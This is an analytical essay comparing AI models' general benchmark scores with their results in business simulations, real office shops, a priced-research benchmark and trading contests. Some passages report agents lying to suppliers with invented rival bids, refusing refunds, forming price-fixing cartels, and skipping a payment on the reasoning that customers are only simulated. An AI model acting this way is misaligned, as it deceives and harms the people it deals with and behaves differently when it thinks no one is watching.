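Bargaining accounts for some of the difference between the two Opus models. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.7 talked suppliers down to about half the price accepted by Opus 4.8, the generally stronger model. In the cola example, a shop that pays 50 cents a can instead of $1 could lower its price to $1.75 and sell 50 cans a week. Its weekly profit from the same customers would be $62.50 instead of $40, an increase of 56%.

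Some of the better deals came from lying. Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that another distributor had quoted a lower price, and Opus 5 also invented bids from suppliers. Money gained by lying counts as much toward the bank balance as money gained by good planning. There is no reason to expect a general benchmark to predict how willing a model is to lie, so some of the disagreement between the two rankings may be unrelated to competence.

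In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run competing vending machines and can write to one another. Customers almost always choose the cheapest product. GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 in the Arena in April 2026, although Opus 4.7 was ahead in the version without competitors. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reports a comment by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that GPT-5.5 won with clean tactics while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and refused refunds. Altman was praising his own company's product, but the result came from Andon Labs.

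Opus 4.8 then lost to both of those models, and Fable 5 lost to GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Together, these contests rank the three Claude models in the reverse order of their general ability. That order would occur by chance one time in six, so it is at most a hint that general ability is less evident when a model faces competitors.

However, models often lost for simple reasons. Opus 4.8 priced its Coke well above its rivals' and kept the price there even when sales stopped, writing about "premium positioning". Recognizing that this pricing had failed didn't require outwitting its rivals.

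Agents can escape a price war by forming a cartel. If the two cola shops agree to charge $2, they share the $40 that a single shop would make. In one run, Opus 4.8 joined a cartel and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. In other Andon Labs business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in nine of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in four of 12, a difference that chance would produce about one time in ten. Fable 5 was also the only model to propose price-fixing in its Arena contest, but it finished behind GPT-5.5, which never accepted.

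### Shops with real customers

A simulation can leave out the people who make a real shop difficult to run. In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 manage a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. According to Willison's *Project Vend*, the model could search the web, keep notes, set prices and talk to customers through the office messaging system. Its instructions were to make a profit and not let its balance fall below zero. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the shop as close to success, but with some curious failures.

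Conversation with customers matters because a model trained to be helpful may be poor at refusing their requests. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven real vending machines that the company had installed in the offices of AI companies and similar firms. The agents decided what to buy and what to charge, Andon Labs staff did the physical work for a fee, and customers could request new products or place custom orders.

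That December, *Wall Street Journal* reporters tested Claude on a kiosk in their office, with a second agent acting as chief executive. The kiosk started with $1,000. According to Futurism, Claude ruined the business by buying a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. Futurism treats Opus 4.6's later success on Vending-Bench as a major improvement, but the comparison is weak because Opus 4.6 did not have to deal with a group of journalists trying to get gifts from it.

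Models may also act differently when they know they are in a simulation. Andon Labs quotes Fable 5 reasoning that it could skip a payment because "customers are part of the simulation anyway". Profit made that way is weak evidence of what the model would earn from real customers, who can complain or stop buying.

Real shops are a poor way to compare models because each shop has one manager at a time. ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation* reports that Gemini lost $6,000 running a café in Stockholm before GPT replaced it. Nobody can know how GPT would have done in the same months. Andon Labs has since begun copying the state of a real business into a simulation to test several models from the same starting point. With enough models and repeated runs, this could give a fairer ranking than real shops or simulations alone.

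### Deciding when to pay for information

A business also has to decide how much to spend on getting its work done. To answer a question, a manager may check the files, pay for a report or call in an expert. In *EcoAgent-Bench*, Wu, Gong and colleagues (2026) turned this kind of choice into 304 tasks with prices and a budget. A local search costs 18 units, reading a document 22, a broader web search 70, a deep research tool 260 and help from a human 520. Some tasks need the expensive tool, and others can be solved with a cheap search. In ten tasks, the evidence doesn't support any answer, so the agent should check it and stop. In many of the others, the agent chooses between a cheap and an expensive model.

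Wu and colleagues define the value of a run as a reward R for a correct answer minus its cost, with cost weighted by a number λ. Going over budget is never worthwhile. If an action costs c and raises the chance of a correct answer from $p_0$ to $p_1$, it is worth buying when

$$R(p_1 - p_0) > \lambda c$$

For example, if R is 1,000 and λ is 1, the deep research tool is worth spending 260 units on only if it raises the chance of being right by more than 26 percentage points. The formula doesn't include the size of the budget, which matters only because it limits which actions the agent can afford. A larger budget should therefore change an agent's behaviour only when it lets the agent afford a tool it needs.

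GPT-5.4 failed the first half of this test. On 115 tasks that needed deep research, the full route to the answer required about 322 units. Wu and colleagues gave the model budgets of 202, 370 and 644 units, and it used the tool zero, one and three times, respectively. In most of these attempts, it used no tools.

On 72 tasks that a cheap search could solve, all three models tested spent more as the budget grew, although they didn't need to. Gemini 2.5 Pro's use of deep research rose from 1.4% to 19.4%. GPT-5.4 never bought deep research on these tasks but still spent almost three times as much at the largest budget as at the smallest.

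One task asked which comics brand a song from a 1977 album refers to. The answer was Marvel. GPT-5.4 had a budget of 480 units, which was enough for the deep research tool. It spent 228 units on searches that each used fewer units, then gave up with 252 left, eight too few for deep research.

Three agents used the priced tools on all 304 tasks. A run counted as a strict success if the agent answered correctly, consulted the evidence where the task required it, and stayed within budget. The last column is a new calculation from the published averages.

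| Model | Strict success | Average cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 24.0% | 207 | about 860 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.4% | 268 | about 1,540 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.9% | 97 | about 2,490 |

GPT-5.4 scores ten points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, yet its success rate was less than a quarter of Gemini's. Its caution had helped it in KellyBench and the Hong Kong trading test, where it kept its stakes small. A model that does very little will rank high when most ways of spending money lose it, but will come last when the job requires spending. The tests used different software, so GPT-5.4's caution may not be a lasting trait. If it is, it would explain why a model's rank can change so much from one economic task to another without any change in its reasoning ability.

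The overall success rate can also mislead. A simple program that always bought deep research, and could read the correct answer once it had paid, succeeded on 76.3% of all tasks but only 12% of those where saving money was the right choice. Wu and colleagues therefore also report an agent's success rate on tasks that mainly test when to spend more or on tasks that test when to save, whichever is lower. The three models scored between 3.6% and 7.3% on that measure.

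Four other agents answered the same questions through coding software and did far better. They never came near a spending limit, so their scores measure only whether they got the answers right. Among these agents, the stronger model from each developer had the higher success rate. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 65.1% and Claude Haiku 56.9%, while GPT-5.5 reached 56.2% and GPT-5.4-mini 53.9%. The gap between the Claude models is just large enough to be statistically significant, but the gap between the GPT models is not. Haiku also answered two more questions correctly than GPT-5.5, a much stronger model.

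### Good answers and costly mistakes

General ability shows more clearly when a model has to produce a defined piece of work. GDPval-AA, a test by Artificial Analysis, has 220 tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a spreadsheet or a set of slides, and ranks models by blind comparisons of their work. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 led GPT-5.5 by about 121 points, which means it should win two out of three comparisons. But Opus 4.8 lost to GPT-5.5 when both ran vending machines. General indexes will correlate with GDPval-AA to some extent because Artificial Analysis includes a version of it in its own index.

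The evidence only partly supports the explanation that general ability helps on a fixed task but not against a market price or a clever opponent. Consistent with that explanation, forecasting accuracy follows general ability, and the Claude models finished in reverse order in the Arena. But Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 also fell behind when they had no rival machines to compete with, and GPT-5.4 came last on research tasks with fixed prices and no opponent. In Galanis's artificial markets, stronger models made larger profits at the expense of weaker ones.

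Another difference, which may matter more, is that a benchmark averages many separate answers, so a bad answer loses only one mark, whereas one bad business decision can cancel out hundreds of good ones. A model can score well on average and still fall short somewhere in most tasks. On the legal tasks in Anthropic's tests, for example, Opus 4.8 met 89% of the individual requirements that experts had written, but it met every requirement in only 9.6% of the tasks. A vending machine owner can likewise answer nearly every email sensibly and still lose most of the year's profit by paying for one worthless membership. If this is the main reason benchmark rankings don't match business results, a model's rate of serious mistakes over long runs should predict its earnings better than its average benchmark score does. Developers could test this with their existing records by counting the costly errors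 in half of a model's runs and comparing them with its balances in the other half.

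## Whether the result belongs to the model or to the agent software

Claude Opus 4.8 finished a simulated year of running a vending machine with almost twice as much money at high effort as at maximum effort, and no single leaderboard position could have predicted both results. This is a problem for the fifth premise, that results belong to the model and not to the agent software, including its risk rules and the thinking time it allows. Software that raised every model's return by the same amount would not weaken the premise, because the ranking would stay the same. A change of software matters here only if it reorders the models.

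### Real money in Alpha Arena

The American research company Nof1 runs Alpha Arena, a contest in which language models trade with real money. In *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, Nof1 asks whether a model can trade systematically "with minimal guidance". In the first season, which began on 18 October 2025 and lasted about 17 days, six models each had $10,000 to trade cryptocurrency perpetuals, contracts that follow a coin's price and never expire. According to Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), a Chinese account of the first two seasons, all six received the same prompt and market data but no news, and could take positions up to 20 times their stake.

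Only two of the six models made money. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives the balances that Nof1's founder shared: $12,231 for Qwen3-Max, $10,489 for DeepSeek, $5,799 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, $5,445 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, $4,208 for Grok and $4,126 for GPT-5. Sina reports different losses for the bottom four and ranks Grok above Gemini, but both put GPT-5 last, even though it scores higher on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index than Gemini 2.5 Pro or Grok 4.

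The models' trading habits differed as much as their results. Qwen traded 43 times and Gemini 238 times, and Claude hardly ever bet on a falling price. All the models ran on the same software, but Sina cautions that the season's results can't be used to separate a model's own tendencies from its reaction to the risk rules in the prompt. Nof1 also found that small changes in wording could shift how often a model traded, which way it bet and how much it staked.

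The next season, in November and December 2025, varied the instructions. Eight models traded tokens that followed American technology shares and the Nasdaq-100 index. Each model had four accounts of $10,000:

- New Baseline added no constraints.
- Monk Mode imposed strict stop-losses, orders that close a position once its loss reaches a set size.
- Situational Awareness showed the model its rivals' balances and ranks.
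- Max Leverage lifted the limits on borrowing.

Six of the 32 accounts made money, but all 32 together lost about a third of their value. Grok 4.20 did best, gaining 34.59% in Situational Awareness. The technology site Aigazine reports that Grok also gained 3.66% in Monk Mode, 1.93% in Max Leverage and 0.48% in New Baseline. These four returns average 10.2%, but Sina reports a combined return of 12.11%.

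A 34-point range for one model suggests that instructions matter a great deal, but the same results also suggest that the model matters. All four Grok accounts were profitable, and only two other accounts were. If the six profitable accounts had been chosen at random, they would have included all four accounts of some model in only about one season in 300. This calculation overstates the evidence because the four accounts traded the same assets on the same days, so one good idea could have made them all profitable.

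Each model had only one account in each mode, so nobody can tell whether seeing its rivals' ranks helped Grok or it was just lucky. Grok made 158 trades in that mode, while Qwen made 1,418 under the same prompt. Qwen had traded patiently when it won the first season, but both the market and the instructions had changed by the second. ThinkAdvisor (2026) likewise describes models making "wildly different decisions" on identical instructions. Nof1 plans to hold the model fixed and vary its thinking time, which would help to separate the model's effect from that of the agent software, but its next season had not started by late November 2026.

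### Five models in four agent designs

Separating the effect of the model from that of the agent software requires testing every model with every agent design. *When Agents Trade* (Qian, Peng and colleagues, 2025) did this in Agent Market Arena, a live test with simulated money that ran through August and September 2025. Each agent decided once a day whether to buy, sell or hold, separately for Tesla, the drug company BioMarin, bitcoin and ether.

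InvestorAgent is a single agent with a memory of its past trades. TradeAgent imitates a trading firm, with analysts, researchers who debate their findings, a trader and a risk manager. HedgeFundAgent combines the views of sixteen specialists, some modelled on famous investors. DeepFundAgent draws on the history of its own portfolio, along with news and price indicators. These were their returns on Tesla:

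| Model | InvestorAgent | TradeAgent | DeepFundAgent | HedgeFundAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | +40.83% | −38.72% | −5.52% | −29.15% |
| GPT-4o | +33.01% | −4.25% | +13.89% | −29.15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +28.91% | −5.43% | −6.96% | −29.15% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | +11.55% | −6.62% | −15.43% | −29.15% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | +10.57% | +21.91% | −8.04% | −29.15% |

Qian, Peng and colleagues conclude that the design of an agent affects its profits more than the model does. They write that InvestorAgent's results on Tesla "cluster tightly" whichever model it uses, but in their table those results differ by as much as 30 points.

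HedgeFundAgent has exactly the same return, volatility and drawdown with all five models, on Tesla and on the other three assets. Qian, Peng and colleagues attribute its stability to its many specialists, whose combined view smooths out differences between models. That could explain similar results, but identical results to two decimal places on four assets over two months suggest that the model had almost no influence on the decisions, or that the table contains an error. In either case, these results can't show how much the model matters in an agent that relies on the model's judgement.

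Much of the difference between designs comes from the HedgeFundAgent row. A new analysis of variance of the published returns splits their variation into average differences between designs, average differences between models, and a remainder that reflects luck and particular combinations of design and model. Averaged over the four assets, differences between designs account for 68% of the variation with all four designs included. Without HedgeFundAgent, designs account for 32%, models for 25% and the remainder for 43%, compared with about 14%, 29% and 57% by chance alone.

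So the design probably had some effect, but there is no sign that any of the five models was consistently better across designs. GPT-4o had the highest average return outside HedgeFundAgent, at 3.5%, although GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 each score about seven points higher on Epoch AI's index.

The order of the models also changed between agents. On Tesla, GPT-4.1 was the best model in InvestorAgent and the worst in TradeAgent, while Gemini 2.0 Flash was the reverse. The rank correlation between the two orderings is −0.6. Each combination was run only once, so the reversal could be due to luck, but a researcher who tested only one agent would have missed it.

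Infinite Ascent, a Swedish company, found a similar reversal a year later. In *Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms*, Fayaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran 200 simulated accounts for seven trading days in October 2026, using Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol, Grok 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The agents worked in groups of ten, whose members either had no contact or shared messages or notes in one of four ways. DeepSeek's most successful group used a message board on which agents could wake one another, and its least successful group read one another's notes, while the reverse was true for Grok.

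Fayaz and colleagues don't claim that the set-up caused this, because each combination of model and software had only one group, whose members tended to buy the same shares. The two worst groups lost $17,418 and $19,748 on semiconductor companies, while the two best lost $163 and $4,197. Losses from one shared bet can therefore look like an effect of the model, the software or both.

The model's name describes only part of such a system. In this experiment, the agents passed their research to helper agents, which ran on other models shared by all four families. The prompt also offered an S&P 500 index fund as a neutral place to keep money. The effect of that sentence ranged from large to almost none, depending on the model. GPT-6.1 Sol's accounts kept an average of 82% of their money in the fund, compared with 56% for Opus, 6% for Grok and less than 1% for DeepSeek. Sol's accounts trailed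 the index by the least, mainly because most of their money was in the fund.

### Changing the rules and keeping the model

Wang's prompt experiments with rta-bench-1 changed one instruction at a time. GPT-5.6 Luna traded nine large-company shares and index funds in the same three periods as the main test, with two seeds per period. This gave six pairs of runs, each with one run that included the extra instruction and one that didn't.

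One rule required the model to hold at least 30% cash when the market looked uncertain or investors were avoiding risk. It cut the share of money in stocks by 30.3 percentage points on average, and the share fell in all six pairs. The maximum drawdown shrank by 9.4 points. The average return fell by 5.6 points, but the confidence interval for that change, from −19.4 to 4.5, includes zero.

The model evidently followed the rule, but this doesn't mean it became better at judging risk. Wang found that a plain instruction to keep 30% in cash at all times reduced the drawdown by 12.7 points. No rule improved the model's choice of shares.

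These changes are large enough to reorder a leaderboard. Adding four risk rules to the prompt, including the cash rule, raised Luna's return by 12.6 points in the falling market of 2022 and lowered it by 25.5 in 2020, when the market recovered from its crash. In Wang's main test, the best and worst models were 9.8 points apart in 2022 and 24.5 apart in 2020. The comparison is rough because the lists of shares were different, but the rules changed Luna's return by about as much as the gap between the best and worst models.

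The results also show that a single small study can easily mislead. In an earlier pilot with three models, the same four rules raised returns by 7.3 points on average, but in the later study they lowered returns by 7.5 points. Neither change was statistically significant.

However, instructions don't override every tendency of a model. Wang told three models that they could borrow enough to hold positions worth twice their money, but none of them borrowed.

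### Settings, stops and the companies that sell them

Two companies that build trading agents have published much larger records of how software affects behaviour. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, describe two fleets of agents that their company, DX Research Group, ran for its users. In one fleet, users chose a risk level on a five-step slider. Each step up raised an agent's leverage by about 0.4 times its stake, for example from 5.0 to 5.4 times.

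The software's display also affected which assets the agents picked. It showed them the three assets that had risen most, and they picked the third 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which it did not show. Automatic orders that closed each position at a 2% loss or a 4% gain improved the average result by 0.39 percentage points per position, mostly by preventing very large losses. None of the 16 exit rules the company examined made the fleet profitable.

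Barton and colleagues conclude that the software around the model shapes an agent's behaviour more than the model's decisions do. They have strong evidence that the software matters, but they can't compare its effect with the model's, because the model hardly varied. All 3,505 agents in the first fleet ran on one version of Qwen, and 86 of the 91 active agents in the second fleet ran on another.

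Barton and colleagues compared three leading models on 416 recorded trading situations and found no measurable difference in the quality of their decisions. But the models' choices were also no better than chance. If the prompt contained no information that helped predict the next price movement, a more capable model could not have made better choices. The company also has a financial reason to favor this finding, since the comparison cost $8.25 with Qwen3.7-Plus and $203.61 with Claude Fable 5. Barton and colleagues do openly report that their agents lost money and that even identical prompts produced results about $3,500 apart.

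The second company, Hygentra AI, sells trading agents to private investors and brokers. *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (Naja, Odtallah and colleagues, 2026) analyses 2,627 positions that the company's four agents closed between February and August 2026, 82% of them simulated. Each position had a declared stop, the price at which the agent would accept a loss, and 97.5% of losses by value stayed within those stops. Naja and colleagues present this as evidence that AI agents can be more disciplined than people.

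The model had little chance to depart from its trading plan, though, because a separate program placed the orders and closed the positions. The model proposed what to trade, in which direction, and where to put the stop and the profit target. A person can cancel a stop and hope that the price recovers, but this model could not, so the 97.5% mostly measures how reliably the program worked. From 13 to 25 August, a configuration setting switched off the program's stops and profit targets.

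Following the rules also didn't determine which agents made money. All four mostly kept to their stops, which limit the size of a loss but don't improve the choice of trades. The agent that bet on price reversals gained 0.84% per trade on average, while the one that followed short-term momentum lost 0.04%. The momentum agent gained 1.14% on its average winning trade and lost 0.92% on its average losing one, so it needed to win 44.7% of its trades to break even, but it won only 42.5%.

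Naja and colleagues cite Agent Market Arena to support their view that the choice of model isn't what limits trading agents. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because much of the measured effect of agent design comes from one agent whose results never change with the model. A company whose product is the control software also has a commercial reason to prefer their conclusion.

### Risk control or cash

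AI-Trader gave its six models identical software, but Fan and colleagues also call the ability to control risk "the key determinant" of whether an agent does well across markets. Their main example is MiniMax-M2, which had the highest return and the smallest maximum drawdown of the six in both American and Chinese shares.

This is partly circular, because a drawdown is itself a loss. In cryptocurrencies, where every model lost money, the six models rank in the same order by drawdown as by return. In the two share markets, the rank correlations between a small drawdown and a high return were 0.31 and 0.43, which is weak evidence with only six models. Low volatility doesn't necessarily mean a good return either. In Chinese shares, GPT-5 lost 3.5% despite having lower volatility than MiniMax-M2. Fan and colleagues write that MiniMax-M2 had the lowest volatility in that market, but their results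 table gives a lower figure for GPT-5.

Their other example is DeepSeek-V3.1, the only model that lost less than the cryptocurrency index. Its cash holdings peaked at 41%, but an account that kept 15% in cash and the rest in the index would have lost the same 12.2%. DeepSeek may have judged the danger well, but its return doesn't show that it did. Wang's cash rule produced a bigger change in cash holdings with one added instruction, so a buyer who wants a cautious agent can add such a rule instead of looking for a cautious model.

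### Thinking time and tools

*TraderBench* reports results for 12 models (its abstract mentions 13) on about 50 tasks. Its finding that longer thinking helps with research but not with trading comes from only one model, Qwen3-32B, which was run once with extended thinking and once without. With extended thinking, the model's score for finding financial information rose from 14.4 to 40.5, while its cryptocurrency score rose by 0.3 and its options score fell by 0.1.

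Qwen3-32B was also one of the seven models that seem to have followed a fixed strategy in cryptocurrencies, so the test doesn't show how extra thinking would affect a model that actively trades, such as GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Pro.

The rise in the information score is more informative because, without extended thinking, Qwen3-32B was poor at fetching facts with the tools provided, even though it had the fourth-best score on reasoning problems that contained all the necessary facts. Models can therefore benefit unequally from the same tools. All 12 models also had a program for pricing options, but scored only 18 to 53 out of 100 on calculating how an option's price responds to changes in the market. *TraderBench* suggests that they entered the wrong inputs or misread the output.

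In an appendix, *TraderBench* tests whether general professional ability predicts trading performance by comparing scores on GDPval, a set of professional tasks, with combined scores for options and cryptocurrencies. The correlation is 0.36, which the paper treats as evidence that the two abilities are fundamentally different. With 12 models, the confidence interval runs from −0.27 to 0.77, which is compatible with anything from a mildly negative to a strongly positive relationship. The GDPval scores are also odd. GPT-4o scored 63.1, well above the much newer GPT-5.2 at 48.9 and more than twice as high as Gemini 3 Pro at 29.2. If those scores are a poor measure of general ability, their correlation with trading scores is weak evidence about whether general ability predicts trading performance.

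### What identical software can isolate

Many of the trading tests give every model the same software, for good reason. If two agents have the same prompt, tools and rules on the same days, neither gets better news or a looser risk limit from its software. Fan and colleagues say they can therefore "confidently" attribute any differences to the models' own reasoning and decisions.

To see how far this holds, write the return of model $m$ in software $s$ as

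$$r_{ms} = \mu + a_m + b_s + c_{ms} + e_{ms}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_m$ is how much better or worse the model does across all software, $b_s$ is the same for the software across all models, $c_{ms}$ is how well this model suits this software, and $e_{ms}$ is luck. If two models use the same software, the difference between their returns is

$$r_{1s} - r_{2s} = (a_1 - a_2) + (c_{1s} - c_{2s}) + (e_{1s} - e_{2s})$$

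Using identical software removes the term $b_s$ from the comparison. Repeated runs over many periods would average out the luck, but the effect of how well each model fits the software would remain as long as the design stayed the same. In Agent Market Arena, GPT-4.1 beat Gemini 2.0 Flash on Tesla by 30 points in one design and lost to it by 61 in another, and either comparison on its own would have seemed fair.

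An agent design can suit some models better than others. One model may need strict instructions that make another overly cautious, or may use tools well only when given time to reason. Developers also usually test a prompt on one or two models before using it with the rest, so it may suit those models best. *TraderBench* acknowledges that its fixed design misses any gains from adapting the agent to each model.

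This matters for the claimed disconnect because LiveTradeBench's correlations describe 21 models in one agent design. Once luck has averaged out, half of the remaining variation in returns within a single design might come from the models' general trading ability and half from their fit with that design. A leaderboard that measured general ability perfectly would then have a correlation of √0.5, or 0.71, with the models' results. Averaging each model's results over four unrelated designs would cut the variance from fit to a quarter and raise the correlation to 0.89. The even split is an assumption, because no trading test has repeated enough combinations of model and design to measure it.

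If each developer built its own agent, no model would be held back by an unsuitable design, but the developer with the best engineers would have an advantage. The best comparison depends on its purpose. Researchers who want to know about models in general should average results over several agent designs. A trading firm that has already chosen its software learns most by testing the candidate models in that software, because it will earn or lose money with that particular combination.
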